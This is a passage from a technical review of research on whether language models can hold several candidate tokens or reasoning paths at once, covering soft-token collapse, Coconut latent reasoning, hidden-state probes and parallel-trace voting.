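| Gemma 4 31B | 0.160 | 0.569 | 0.409 |

Every trained model preserved mixtures less well than its untrained copies, and larger trained models did worse than smaller ones. Larger untrained copies also scored lower, so the architecture accounts for part of the trend. The difference between trained and untrained networks also grew with size, except between the 9B and 27B Qwen models.

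A low score can come from a smooth but lopsided response as well as from a sudden switch. For example, α(w) = w² would score 0.333, almost the same as Qwen3.5-4B. But in the trained networks, the plotted responses become more step-like with depth, which supports interpreting the low scores as collapse.

In Qwen3.5-4B, the score had fallen to 0.507 a quarter of the way through the network and kept falling to the end. In Gemma 4 E4B, it fell to 0.385 at the same depth, then recovered to 0.539 at the midpoint. A low score partway through therefore does not mean that the network has permanently lost the second word.

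The untrained copies show that learned weights matter, but they don't show which stage of training is responsible. The Gemma models were already instruction-tuned, so their weights reflect post-training as well as pretraining.

### How collapse develops during pretraining

Rizvi-Martel and colleagues used Pythia-1B, a base model with public checkpoints from throughout pretraining, to separate the effects of pretraining from those of post-training. They mixed randomly chosen tokens in equal proportions and used the logit lens to measure the entropy of the model's predictions at each layer. In the fully pretrained model, entropy fell sharply in the last layers, however many tokens they mixed. When the model's parameters were randomly initialized, entropy stayed near its maximum.

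In Pythia-1B, the entropy at the final layer started near its maximum and fell gradually during pretraining. Post-training cannot explain this result, because the model had none. The decoding rule cannot explain it either, because entropy is measured before any token is picked.

However, low entropy means only that the network's prediction is confident, not that the network follows one part of the mixture. Pretraining also lowers entropy after ordinary tokens, so comparing mixtures with single tokens at the same checkpoints would show how much of the drop is specific to mixtures.

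Rizvi-Martel and colleagues also gave equal weights to the top 3, 10 or 15 tokens in QwQ-32B and Qwen2-1.5B. By the middle layers, the logit-lens predictions were close to those for the top-ranked token alone. Equal weights avoid the near-purity problem, but logit-lens predictions from middle layers can be similar for very different inputs. The evidence would be stronger if the predictions were clearly further from those for the other tokens in the mixture.

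An earlier experiment found a similar pattern without soft tokens. In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) took the vectors that two prompts produce after the first layer, moved step by step from one to the other, and measured how much the network's final vector had changed.

With random weights, the model's output changed at a nearly constant rate. After training, it stayed almost the same near each end and jumped in between. The jump was steeper after more training in two OLMo models, and in larger models in both the OLMo and Qwen2 families. These tests used 1,000 pairs of unrelated text fragments, each ten tokens long.

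The jump also depended on how different the prompts were. In Qwen2-0.5B, it appeared between "The house at the end of the street was very" and the same text with "in" in place of "very", which call for different continuations. Between "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", the change was close to linear. Janiak and colleagues also saw jumps in GPT, Pythia, Phi and Llama models, but not in Gemma. Backour used a different test and found collapse in the newer Gemma 4 models.

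Training may produce these flat regions because the network is less sensitive to its own errors when small disturbances to an internal vector leave the prediction unchanged. Pretraining also never exposes the network to mixtures of tokens.

### Mixtures that partly survive

Some mixtures have smoother effects. In *Language Models Are Implicitly Continuous*, Marro, Evangelista and colleagues (2025) mixed "apples" and "bananas" and asked Llama 3 whether the result was red. As the weight moved from one word to the other, the answer changed smoothly between "yes" and "no". When asked for the most common colour, several models gave "red" for apples, "yellow" for bananas and "green" for intermediate mixtures.

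These models neither simply followed the larger component nor kept both answers in proportion. A network that processed the words in parallel would have divided its probability between red and yellow. The evidence comes from a few examples, and the two words are closely related, like "mist" and "dust".

In *Superposed Decoding*, Shen, Fan and colleagues (2024) generated three short completions at once by feeding Llama-2-7B a weighted average of the latest token in each. They compared the model's output for this mixture with the weighted average of its outputs for the separate tokens. The mean cosine similarity stayed at or above 0.6 for the first ten steps, so they limited completions to about ten tokens.

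A similarity of 0.6 is far from exact, and the method relies partly on a program outside the network. This program stores the three completions as text and uses statistics on short word sequences to decide which next token suits which completion. The completions also tended to differ only in wording, such as "struck an iceberg" and "hit an iceberg". The method therefore shows that a network can make some use of a mixture of similar tokens, but not that it can hold different strategies at once.

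### How feedback amplifies a small lead

Even a network that preserved mixtures perfectly could lose them when it converts scores into probabilities. Suppose a mixture of tokens A and B, with weights w and 1 − w, produces exactly the weighted average of the scores that each token produces alone:

$$z = w\,z_A + (1-w)\,z_B$$

The softmax, which converts scores into probabilities, takes the exponential of each score. Adding scores therefore becomes multiplying probabilities:

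$$P_w(y)\;\propto\;P_A(y)^{\,w}\,P_B(y)^{\,1-w}$$

This is a geometric mixture, like the multiplicative reference in Kawamura and colleagues' test, rather than an ordinary average. It could explain the green fruit. Suppose the probabilities of red, green and yellow are 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02 for "apples", and 0.02, 0.15 and 0.83 for "bananas". With equal weights, the geometric mixture gives red 0.29, green 0.41 and yellow 0.30, making green the most likely color even though it isn't for either word alone.

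In soft-token reasoning, these probabilities become the weights of the next mixture, so the distortion can build up. Backour analysed a simplified case in which only A and B can come next. Let Δ_A be the log of the odds of A over B when the network reads A alone, and Δ_B the same quantity when it reads B alone. Two numbers then describe the step:

$$L=\frac{\Delta_A-\Delta_B}{2},\qquad b=\frac{\Delta_A+\Delta_B}{2}$$

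L measures how strongly the two tokens disagree about what comes next, and b measures any preference they share. It is convenient to replace w with u = 2w − 1, which is −1 for pure B, 0 for an even mixture and 1 for pure A. The log-odds after the mixture are wΔ_A + (1 − w)Δ_B, which equals b + Lu. Converting these log-odds back into a weight gives the next value of u:

$$u'=\tanh\!\left(\frac{b+Lu}{2}\right)$$

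Physicists use the same equation to describe how a magnet becomes magnetised. When b is 0 and the mixture is nearly even, tanh(x) is close to x, so each step multiplies u by about L/2. A small lead therefore grows if L is above 2 and shrinks if L is below 2.

The table shows the percentage of A over four steps with b = 0. The last column shows what would happen if the network instead predicted an ordinary average of the two distributions.

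| Step | L = 4, starting at 60% | L = 1, starting at 60% | L = 1, starting at 90% | L = 4, ordinary average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 60 | 90 | 60 |
| 1 | 69 | 55 | 69 | 60 |
| 2 | 82 | 52 | 59 | 59 |
| 3 | 93 | 51 | 55 | 59 |
| 4 | 97 | 51 | 52 | 59 |

With L = 4, a modest lead grows and levels off at about 98%. With L = 1, mixtures that started at 60% and 90% both drift towards 50%. Under ordinary averaging, the 60/40 mixture barely changes, so the geometric mixing causes the rapid collapse in the first column.

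The threshold is easy to exceed. With b = 0, L = 2 means each token gives its own continuation a probability of 0.88 and the other's 0.12. Two tokens that lead to clearly different text often differ by more than that.

A shared preference can overturn the initial lead. With L = 4 and b = −1, a mixture that starts at 60% A falls to 45% A after one step and 20% after two. The token with the larger initial weight is therefore sure to win only when b is close enough to zero.

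### Values measured in real continuations

Backour ran Qwen3.5-4B and Gemma 4 E4B for 50 steps on each of the 1,000 items to find out which side of the threshold real models are on. At every step, the model processed the two pure tokens separately, and each token's most probable continuation became the next A or B. The program then averaged the two sets of scores, applied the softmax, and used the probabilities of the two continuations as the new weights.

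The median L stayed mostly above 2 in both models, and b was much smaller. Mixtures that began slightly above or below 50/50 quickly moved to opposite extremes.

Part of this follows from the design. Because A and B are the top-ranked continuations of their own branches, L can't be negative and the absolute value of b can't exceed L. L is also large whenever the two branches assign high probability to different tokens, and reasoning models assign a probability close to 1 to most tokens they write. The measurements also show that L usually exceeds 2, which does not follow from the equations.

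The program also averaged the scores itself, so the network never processed a mixture in these runs. The runs isolate the effect of the softmax, but they do not show how much it contributes to the collapse in an actual Soft Thinking run. If the network has already discarded one token before the last layer, the softmax adds little to the collapse.

Backour then tested whether a different temperature would prevent the loss. Dividing the scores by a temperature divides L by the same amount, so Backour applied a range of temperatures to the measured values of L, starting from mixtures of 75/25 and 25/75. The two mixtures moved to opposite extremes when the adjusted L was well above 2 and merged at 50/50 when it was well below 2. The switch between these outcomes came close to 2, as predicted.

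This sweep reused recorded values of L, so it confirms that the theory holds when L varies from step to step, but it is not a new test of the networks. It does show why raising the temperature is not a solution, since even at exactly L = 2, with b = 0, a 75/25 mixture declines to about 65/35 after ten steps.

### Mixtures of more than two tokens

A more flexible remedy would adjust the weights before each step to cancel the coming distortion. Backour proved a lower limit on how much information about the context such a correction needs. A mixture of K tokens has K − 1 independent weights, because the weights add up to 1. If small changes in the context can push the mixture in all K − 1 directions, the correction needs at least K − 1 numbers that depend on the context.

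For a mixture of 15 tokens, that means at least 14 numbers, which is few compared with the 5,120 in each of QwQ-32B's internal vectors. The proof rules out a fixed adjustment, such as a single temperature for every step, but it does not make correction impossible. Backour did not measure whether the context pushes mixtures in every direction. If it affects only a few directions, the minimum is lower.

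Another method, Coconut, avoids the softmax by feeding the network's final internal vector back as the next input. This removes the feedback problem but not the distortion inside the network.

### From word pairs to lines of reasoning

Words such as "coal" and "sky" are much simpler than two ways of solving a problem. The benchmark requires an immediate one-word answer, and questions such as "hot or cold?" have no correct answer for a mixture of "lava" and "fridge". Picking one of the two may be a sensible response to a forced choice. The benchmark also selects words with confident and different answers, so it favours the kind of dissimilar pairs for which Janiak and colleagues found the sharpest jumps.

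The word-pair results are only weak evidence that a model considers one strategy at a time. A strategy usually takes many tokens to express, and a network could track it in its internal vectors for earlier text even if it cannot preserve a mixture of tokens at one input position. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues suggest that useful parallel exploration would need to combine whole strategies rather than individual tokens.

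### The layer at which a prediction settles

Settling on a prediction in the last layers may also be what a next-token predictor should do, because each pass has to end with a next-token distribution, and the correct one is often concentrated on one token. For reasoning, it matters whether the network settles too early.

Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) measured this with the logit lens in *Think Deep, Not Just Long*. For each token, they recorded the first layer whose prediction came within a Jensen-Shannon divergence of 0.5 of the final layer's prediction. A token counts as "deep-thinking" if that layer is in about the last 15% of layers, which means layer 31 or later in a 36-layer network. The token counts as settled from that layer on, even if the predictions of later layers move away again.

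Across eight variants of reasoning models and four benchmarks, answers with a larger share of deep-thinking tokens tended to be more accurate. The correlation between this share and accuracy averaged 0.69, compared with −0.59 for answer length. Chen and colleagues sorted the answers into five groups and correlated the group averages, which hides most of the variation between individual answers. Two of the 32 combinations of model and benchmark had negative correlations, the lowest being −0.66.

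Meng and colleagues compared base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning. In the base version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the entropy of the logit-lens predictions fell below 2.5 nats by layer 10. In the trained version, it stayed above 5 nats until somewhere between layers 15 and 20. Reinforcement learning can therefore reduce the variety of a model's answers while making each prediction settle at a later layer, so the two kinds of narrowing need separate measurements.

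Within a single base model, the depth at which predictions settled was only weakly linked to accuracy. Among 8,000 solutions by Qwen2.5-Math-7B to MATH-500 problems, accuracy rose from 17% in the group that settled earliest to 41% in the group that settled latest. But when a correct solution was compared with an incorrect one, the correct one settled later only about 60% of the time, against 50% by chance. The difference between base and trained versions was also smaller for DeepSeek-Math-7B.

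Late settling is common, so it is a limited sign of good reasoning. Hu (2026), in *Dancing Tokens on the Vocabulary Network from LLM Generation*, found that tokens settled late in most of the six open models studied. *Integrated and Cross-Architecture Interpretation of LLM Reasoning* (2026) likewise criticises the deep-thinking measure for flagging too many tokens to be informative on its own.

The pattern can also differ between model families and tasks. *Bottom-up Policy Optimization* (2025) reports that predictions converge gradually over the upper layers in Qwen3 models but only at the final layer in Llama models. *Context-Aware Decoding for Faithful Vision-Language Generation* (2026) found that three vision-language models settled later on hallucinated tokens than on truthful ones, so settling later is not always better.

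A network can be uncertain about the next token in its early layers without considering more than one solution. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) found that early layers tend to predict common tokens, which later layers replace as they take in more of the context. Predictions of grammatical words settle in earlier layers than predictions of content words, recalled facts and the results of reasoning. If the top prediction changes from "the" to "quadratic" between layers 10 and 30, the network may still have used only one method throughout.

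## Whether training can make a model carry several paths at once

Pretraining seems to teach networks to resolve a mixture of tokens into a single token. Several groups have therefore trained models for latent reasoning, in which a network takes continuous vectors back as input instead of turning them into text. The best evidence that such a network can hold several candidates at once comes from small models trained from scratch on graph problems. Fine-tuned language models can reach the same accuracy without using the vectors.

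### Coconut

*Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2024) introduced Coconut, short for "chain of continuous thought". After reading the question, the model uses the vector from its last layer, which the paper calls a continuous thought, as its next input. It repeats this for a set number of steps and then writes its answer in ordinary tokens.

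Training starts with solutions written out in full and removes the text in stages. One or two thoughts replace the first written step, then further thoughts replace the second, until only the answer remains. The loss covers only the remaining text, so thoughts are trained to help predict that text, with no direct constraint on what they contain.

To test the method on search, Hao and colleagues built ProsQA. Each problem lists facts about invented categories, for example that every grimpus is a rorpus, and asks which of two categories someone belongs to. The facts form a directed graph, and the correct category is the one that a chain of facts connects to that person. Many chains lead to dead ends. The accuracies for GPT-2, a small model from 2019, were:

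| Training | ProsQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Written chain of thought | 77.5% | 42.9% |
| Answer only | 76.7% | 16.5% |
| Coconut | 97.0% | 34.1% |
| Coconut's stages, with learned pause tokens instead of thoughts | 96.6% | 24.1% |
| Coconut's stages, with no thoughts | 95.5% | 21.6% |

On ProsQA, Coconut beat written reasoning by 19.5 points, but the same training stages without continuous thoughts produced 18 of those points. Continuous thoughts helped more on GSM8K, but Coconut still did worse than written reasoning there.

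The claim that Coconut searches in parallel rests on what the model writes when it has to stop thinking early. In one problem, the facts placed a person called Alex in four categories. After one thought, the model gave its highest probability, 0.33, to one of them, "lempus". After two thoughts, it gave 0.87 to "rorpus", which follows from "grimpus", another of Alex's four categories. Across the test set, the probabilities were also more spread out after the first thought than after the second.

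Hao and colleagues compare this to breadth-first search, which explores everything one step from the start, then everything two steps away, and so on. The probabilities show that the model had not committed to "lempus", but a model that had not yet worked out the answer would also spread its probability. The model can reread the question at every step, so it could have found "rorpus" without keeping "grimpus" in the first thought.

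### A proof that one vector can hold a search frontier

Zhu, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning by Superposition*, proved that a network with only two layers can perform this kind of search. The task is to decide which of two nodes in a directed graph can be reached from a starting node. Their construction gives every node v a vector u of length 1 that is perpendicular to all the others. After c steps, the thought is an equal mixture of the nodes within c steps of the start, a set written V_c:

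$$t_c=\frac{1}{\sqrt{|V_c|}}\sum_{v\in V_c}u_v$$

Suppose a graph has edges from A to B, A to C, B to D, C to E and F to G, and the question is whether A leads to D or to G. The search starts with A alone. The first thought contains A, B and C, and the second contains A, B, C, D and E.

To produce the next thought, the first layer copies the vectors of each edge's two nodes to that edge's position in the prompt. The second layer takes the inner product of the current thought with each edge's source node. This is positive if the thought contains the node and zero otherwise, so the thought attends mainly to edges that lead out of nodes it already contains. The network adds the target nodes of those edges to the thought, then removes the small weights from stray attention and makes the remaining weights equal.

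At the end, the network takes the inner product of each candidate with the last thought. In the example, this is 1/√5 (about 0.45) for D and 0 for G, so the network answers D.

The construction needs as many thoughts as the graph's diameter, which is the largest number of steps needed to get from one node to another it can reach. For written chains of thought, the best known result for a network with a fixed number of layers takes a number of steps that grows with the square of the number of nodes. Nobody has proved that written chains need that many, so the true gap may be smaller. A thought in this construction records which nodes the search has reached but not how it reached them, which is much less than holding two worked-out strategies.

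The proof shows that suitable weights exist, but not that training can find them. To test this, Zhu and colleagues trained a two-layer model from scratch on ProsQA problems in which every node was a single token. The model solved nearly all of the problems when trained with Coconut and about 75% when trained on written chains. A 12-layer model trained on written chains solved 83%.

The trained thoughts were more similar to the vectors of reachable nodes than to those of unreachable ones, as the construction predicts. The model kept several paths but gave increasing weight to one. At the fourth step, edges on the correct path had an average attention score of 2.23, compared with 0.61 for all edges at the search frontier and 0.12 for unreachable edges.

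### How alternatives survive training on a single path

These models were trained on only one correct path per problem, so it is surprising that they kept any others. *Emergence of Superposition* (Zhu, Hao and colleagues, 2025) explains this with a quantity μ, which measures how strongly a thought attends to edges leading out of the nodes it holds.

If μ is zero, the graph has no effect on the model's choice. If μ is very large, the model puts nearly all its probability on whichever node has the most incoming edges, because each edge adds to that node's score. Suppose node X has two incoming edges from nodes in the thought, node Y has one, and each edge adds s to the score. X is then eˢ times as likely as Y, so it gets 73% of their combined probability when s is 1 and 99.3% when s is 5.

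During training, μ changes at a rate proportional to:

$$d^* - F(\mu)$$

Here d* is the number of edges from nodes in the thought to the correct next node. F(μ) is the average of this count over all nodes, weighted by the model's current predictions. Most nodes in a large graph have no such edges, so F starts near zero and μ rises. If Y is the correct node, d* is 1, and μ stops rising when the average reaches 1, with Y still holding a share of the probability. If X is correct, μ grows without limit.

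If the loss rewards the model for predicting any reachable node, μ always grows without limit. This loss depends only on the total probability of the reachable nodes, so it does not penalise a model that abandons the alternatives by putting nearly all of that probability on one node.

In experiments by Zhu and colleagues, the attention gap between frontier edges and other edges levelled off when they trained the model on one path per problem, but kept growing when they used a version of the other loss. Their mathematical analysis is narrower because it uses a simplified form of attention and assumes that the first layer already copies the nodes correctly.

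### Removing the thoughts

If a model searches by means of its thoughts, removing them should lower its accuracy. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues tried this on ProsQA with fine-tuned language models, including three from the SmolLM2 family, and with GPT-2-style networks trained from scratch:

| Model | With thoughts | Without thoughts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, fine-tuned | 99.0% | 99.0% |
| SmolLM2-135M, fine-tuned | 93.3% | 92.3% |
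| SmolLM2-360M, fine-tuned | 98.7% | 98.0% |
| SmolLM2-1.7B, fine-tuned | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| 2 layers, from scratch | 94.5% | 13.8% |
| 4 layers, from scratch | 96.2% | 16.0% |
| 8 layers, from scratch | 95.2% | 53.0% |
| 12 layers, from scratch | 91.2% | 34.1% |

The fine-tuned models lost at most one point. When the researchers converted GPT-2's thoughts into token probabilities, the final answer dominated before the first step and at every step after it. In a model trained to write its reasoning, the correct next node dominated the early steps, and the answer became dominant only at the end. Fine-tuned Coconut therefore seems to find the answer while reading the question and carry it through the thoughts.

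The models trained from scratch clearly depended on their thoughts, which looked more like a search. The correct next node had the highest probability, but neighbouring nodes that were dead ends also had substantial probability.

The size of the drop is harder to interpret. Guessing between the two options would give 50%, so a model that scores 13.8% must often give neither option or systematically pick the wrong one. Removing the thoughts may have left it with an input format it had not learned to handle. When Rizvi-Martel and colleagues trained the two-layer model with three random seeds, average accuracy still fell from 96.0% to 30.9%. Swapping in thoughts from a different problem would test whether their content matters without changing the format.

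The two groups also differ in more than pretraining. The from-scratch models solved simplified problems with a vocabulary of 40 tokens and went through different training stages. Capacity alone does not explain the contrast, since even a 12-layer model as wide as GPT-2 relied on its thoughts when trained from scratch. Models that first learned to write out their reasoning and then switched to Coconut also kept several candidates, so training on written tokens does not always prevent superposition. However, these models had seen far less text than GPT-2.

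Width, the number of entries in each internal vector, mattered more than depth. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues compared networks with about 15 million parameters each:

| Layers | Width | With thoughts | Without thoughts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 768 | 96.0% | 30.9% |
| 4 | 544 | 91.8% | 39.7% |
| 8 | 384 | 81.6% | 73.2% |
| 12 | 320 | 72.4% | 70.0% |

The deeper networks here are also narrower. Most of the decline probably comes from the reduced width, because at a constant width of 768, going from 2 to 12 layers lowered the score by only about three points. No network with a width of 64 or less scored above 68.3%, even with up to 12 layers.

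Too few dimensions may be part of the reason. The proof uses perpendicular token vectors, which need at least as many dimensions as there are tokens. Its construction has three blocks of that size, so a 40-token vocabulary needs 120 dimensions, plus some for position. But the 12-layer network had 320 dimensions and still did poorly, so this can't be the whole explanation.

### Why readable candidates may not be in use

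Even when a researcher can read several candidates, such as D and E, from a thought, the model may not be using them. The whole graph is in the prompt, so later vectors can carry traces of it even if the model takes its answer directly from the prompt.

In *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026) tested this by looking for the search pattern in models that should not have it. One control went through Coconut's training stages but used learned pause tokens instead of fed-back vectors. It showed the same pattern as Coconut, with probability shifting towards the correct branch and entropy falling from the first step to the second. Another version kept the fed-back vectors but mixed up the training stages, and the pattern reversed. The pattern therefore depends more on the order of training than on feeding vectors back.

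They also removed the thoughts from fine-tuned GPT-2 models. CODI, included for comparison, trains a model to compress written reasoning into continuous vectors.

| Model | Graph problems, with and without thoughts | Arithmetic, with and without thoughts |
|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 98.0%, 97.8% | 35.7%, 7.7% |
| Coconut with mixed stages | 96.0%, 91.8% | 30.8%, 39.1% |
| Pause tokens | 95.4%, 95.6% | 26.4%, 21.4% |
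| CODI | 80.0%, 80.0% | 41.8%, 25.6% |

Coconut showed the clearest signs of superposition on the graph problems that were supposed to demonstrate parallel search, but it didn't need its thoughts to solve those problems. It did need them for arithmetic, where they rarely contained two different intermediate results.

The one exception in the table is the arithmetic result for the version with mixed stages, which did better without its thoughts. It scored close to the 41.9% of a model trained to write out its reasoning, so it may have gone back to doing the same.

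Removal can also miss a real influence, because a network may have a second way to reach the answer. Aswal and colleagues therefore inserted the thoughts from one problem while the model was solving another with a different answer. If the thoughts carried the answer, the output should have shifted towards the first problem's answer. In arithmetic, it shifted strongly when they inserted all the thoughts together, but on graph problems the thoughts had almost no effect.

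The graph thoughts could still influence Coconut's answers somewhat, even though the model did not need them. Greatly amplifying the directions to which the loss was most sensitive changed the answers more often than amplifying random directions did. These experiments used at most six thoughts, and the main results come from GPT-2, so larger models may behave differently.

### Attempts with larger models

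Coconut is difficult to scale because it needs written solutions to learn from and must compute its thoughts one after another during training. Reinforcement learning could remove the need for written solutions, but it requires varied traces. *Multiplex Thinking* (2026) points out that ordinary soft tokens cannot supply this variety because they involve no random choices.

Butt, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2025), in *Soft Tokens, Hard Truths*, solved this by adding random noise to the soft tokens, which let them train on hundreds of continuous tokens per solution. According to *Learning to Reason with Mixture of Tokens* (2025), they tested Llama and Qwen models of up to 8 billion parameters on mathematics.

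The best results came from training with soft tokens and then answering questions with ordinary tokens. Soft tokens may therefore help a model explore during training. But the trained model did best when it followed a single written path, which is evidence against parallel reasoning as the source of the gain.

In *LLM Latent Reasoning as Chain of Superposition*, Deng, Pang and colleagues (2025) keep their latent tokens within the space of the model's vocabulary, because pretrained models have trouble interpreting the raw vectors that Coconut feeds back. They report that each latent step has higher entropy than a written step, and that the model holds several reasoning chains rather than a compressed version of one. The entropy result is open to the same objection as Coconut's search pattern, which is that uncertainty in a latent state does not show that the model compares the alternatives.

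Suleymanzade, Gozeten and colleagues (2026), in *MUX*, tell the model directly what each latent token should contain. The target is a weighted mixture of all the tokens in one written reasoning step. In the default version, each token has 0.9 times the weight of the one before it:

$$m=\sum_{j=1}^{S}\alpha_j\,\text{onehot}(r_j),\qquad \alpha_j=\frac{0.9^{\,j-1}}{\sum_{k=1}^{S}0.9^{\,k-1}}$$

Here r_j is the j-th of the step's S tokens, and onehot(r_j) is a vector with a 1 for that token and 0 for every other. For the step "3+3=6", the five weights are 0.244, 0.220, 0.198, 0.178 and 0.160. The token "3" appears first and third, so its total is 0.442. No other set of positions has the same total, so one can recover the original order from the mixture.

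MUX did better than earlier latent methods in all 32 comparisons on mathematics. With Llama 3.1 8B, it scored 68.1% on GSM8K, compared with 71.7% for written reasoning and 64.1% for the next best latent method. But a vector that mixes "3", "+", "=" and "6" holds one step of one solution. The scores show that a model can learn to pack several words into a vector, but not that it can hold rival paths.

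The method's search tasks are more relevant because the tokens in a mixture stand for competing states in those tasks. One task is to put a plus or minus sign before each number in a list to make the total as small as possible without being negative. For 3, 5 and 4, the possible totals are 3 and −3 after one number, then 8, −2, 2 and −8 after two. The best final total is 3 − 5 + 4 = 2. The other task is to decide whether five cards can make 24 when combined from left to right.

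| Method | Signed sums | Making 24 |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 68.4% | 74.4% |
| Written chain of thought | 84.6% | 84.3% |
| Coconut | 92.8% | 78.6% |
| CoT2, another continuous method | 98.9% | 85.0% |
| MUX | 99.6% | 88.7% |

Suleymanzade and colleagues argue that the model must have followed several states in parallel, because it covered all the states with only one latent token per level of the search. They also prove that a sequence of continuous tokens can carry out a complete breadth-first search.

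The argument assumes that the search happens in the latent tokens. But models that answered immediately solved 68% and 74% of the problems, so much of the computation may happen while the network reads the question. This possibility matters because Coconut's accuracy on ProsQA stayed high even after its thoughts were removed. The case for parallel search would be much stronger if MUX's accuracy fell sharply when its latent tokens were replaced with those from a different problem.

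### Unused solutions in models that write ordinary tokens

A model that writes one token at a time could still represent other solutions in its hidden states. Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, tested this in small models trained to find a path between two nodes in a graph. Each graph contained two correct paths and a decoy, and the three paths shared no nodes. For the problems a model solved, the researchers tested whether its hidden states, before it wrote anything, contained information about the correct path it did not choose.

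Hidden states have too many dimensions for a direct comparison, so they trained a separate network to compress the states from the whole prompt into one of a limited set of codes, Z. Another network did the same for the paths. They then measured the mutual information between the codes, which is how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other:

$$I(A;B)=\sum_{a,b}p(a,b)\log\frac{p(a,b)}{p(a)\,p(b)}$$

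If A and B each have two equally likely values and always match, their mutual information is 0.69 nats. If they are unrelated, it is 0. The result is a ratio:

$$\frac{I(Z_{\text{prompt}};\,Z_{\text{unused correct path}})}{I(Z_{\text{prompt}};\,Z_{\text{decoy}})}$$

A ratio above 1 means the hidden states contain more information about the unused correct path than about the decoy. For four-node paths, the ratio was 7.60 in models trained to predict the next token and 6.29 in models trained to predict several tokens ahead. For six-node paths, the ratios were only 1.45 and 1.82.

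The models therefore distinguished a correct path from a decoy even when they did not write the correct path. It is less clear how much information they stored, because a ratio of 7.60 could come from 0.76 and 0.10 nats or from 0.0076 and 0.0010 nats. The models had also learned only path-finding. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues studied natural text too, but they did not test for unused continuations there. The result therefore does not show that a general language model represents the quadratic formula while it solves an equation by factoring.

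The information could also be a by-product of finding the path. On the shorter task, the hidden states contained more information about the second intermediate node than about the first, which suggests the models worked backwards from the goal. A backward search would pass through both correct paths even if the models never compared them.

*Before the Choice* (Sion, November 2026) sets out what such a finding can and cannot establish. A hidden state may contain information about an alternative without the model having worked through it, and that information may not affect what the model chooses. Separate evidence is needed to show that the information is present, that the model worked through the alternative, and that the information affects the choice. The last requires an experiment that changes the information and observes the choice.

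Sion also identified a way a probe can appear to find an alternative in the hidden state when it isn't there. If a problem can be solved in exactly two ways, by factoring or with the formula, a probe that detects that the model is about to factor can output the formula by elimination.

Sion's own experiments found no clear sign of unchosen paths. In the main test, a probe of the hidden states got both members of a matched pair right 2.0% of the time, compared with 19.5% for a baseline that used only the text and the model's choice. A later test kept the model's choice the same and changed which unchosen path continued, so the probe could not find the answer by elimination. The probe was right 52.1% of the time, which is not reliably better than the 50% expected by chance. Sion does not conclude that the alternatives were absent, since a different probe might have found them.

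## Whether running several traces in parallel widens the search

A simpler way to pursue several solutions is to run several ordinary traces on the same problem and combine the results. If the search is narrow only because there is a single trace, running several should work better than running one with the same total compute. But if the model strongly favors one approach to the problem, the extra traces will mostly repeat the first.

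In their survey of parallel reasoning, Wang and colleagues divide the approach into three steps: splitting or copying the question, running the model on each part or copy, and combining the outputs. The systems below copy the question, so any variety has to come from sampling or training.

### ParaThinker

Wen and colleagues designed ParaThinker to counter the "tunnel vision" they had inferred from experiments with flawed beginnings. They fine-tuned two Qwen models, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, on about 6,200 problems with six solutions each. Both models had already been trained on DeepSeek-R1's traces.

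ParaThinker first writes up to eight paths at once. Each path starts with its own control token, meant to send it in a different direction. While writing a path, the model can attend only to the question and that path's earlier text. All paths stop when the first one finishes or reaches the token limit. In the merging stage, the model attends to the question and every path, then writes one final answer. A learned vector for each path helps the model tell them apart.

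The table shows average accuracy on four sets of mathematics problems:

| Method | Token limit | 1.5B model | 7B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| One trace | 128K | 49.8% | 68.9% |
| Majority vote over eight traces | 8 × 16K | 60.4% | 76.4% |
| ParaThinker with eight paths | 8 × 16K | 63.2% | 77.0% |

ParaThinker beat the single long trace by 13.4 points with the smaller model and 8.1 with the larger one. A majority vote over traces from the original models, without extra training, gave 10.6 and 7.5 of those points, so most of the gain comes from having several traces. As with the early voting results on GSM8K, this doesn't show that the traces used different methods.

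The token limits were equal, but token use may have differed because the model can end a single trace before it reaches the limit. Raising that limit from 32K to 128K barely changed accuracy, so the long traces may have left much of it unused.

Splitting a small token budget also lowers accuracy. With a total limit of 8K tokens on AIME 2024, the 1.5B model scored 23.5% with one trace and 7.9% with eight, which had about 1,000 tokens each.

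### Why sixteen traces can share one mistake

Suppose each trace independently gives the correct answer with probability 0.4 and makes the same error with probability 0.6. A majority vote over 16 traces, with ties broken at random, gives the error 79% of the time, compared with 60% for a single trace. Yet at least one of the 16 traces is correct in 99.97% of cases.

The result is very different if the errors vary:

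| Wrong answers | One trace correct | Vote over 16 traces correct | Effective number of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the same | 40% | 21% | 2.0 |
| Spread evenly over six answers | 40% | 88% | 5.7 |

The last column gives the effective number of answers, calculated with the same formula as the effective number of strategies. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) uses this number as an indicator of diversity.

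Across a whole benchmark, shared mistakes make the errors of different traces correlated. If the average correlation is ρ, then N votes are worth only as much as this number of independent ones:

$$N_{\text{eff}}=\frac{N}{1+(N-1)\rho}$$

*Model Capability Dominates* (2026), which draws lessons from a mathematics competition for AI systems, calculates that eight attempts are equivalent to 2.6 independent votes when ρ is 0.3. Sixteen attempts would be equivalent to 2.9, and the equivalent number of votes could not exceed 1/0.3, or about 3.3, however many attempts were made.

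*Odds Law* (2026) adds that voting still converges on the correct answer if each voter is right more than half the time on every problem. On problems where a shared mistake pushes accuracy below half, adding voters makes that mistake more likely to win.

*Model Capability Dominates* concludes that giving each trace a different instruction, such as "small cases first" or "work backwards", is not an effective remedy.

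### When parallel paths become alike

Paths within one response can also converge. In *Parallel Thinking for Large Language Model with Path Diversity*, Qian, Dong and colleagues (2026) reproduced Parallel-R1, which uses reinforcement learning to teach a model to open parallel paths partway through a solution and then summarise them. GPT-5-mini compared the two paths in each of 1,156 cases and scored 61.8% of the pairs at least 0.9 for similarity.

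In one case, the model had to count the complex numbers z for which z⁵ equals the conjugate of z. It made an algebra mistake before starting the two parallel paths and got 8 instead of 7. Both paths repeated the mistake, and in its summary the model took their agreement as confirmation.

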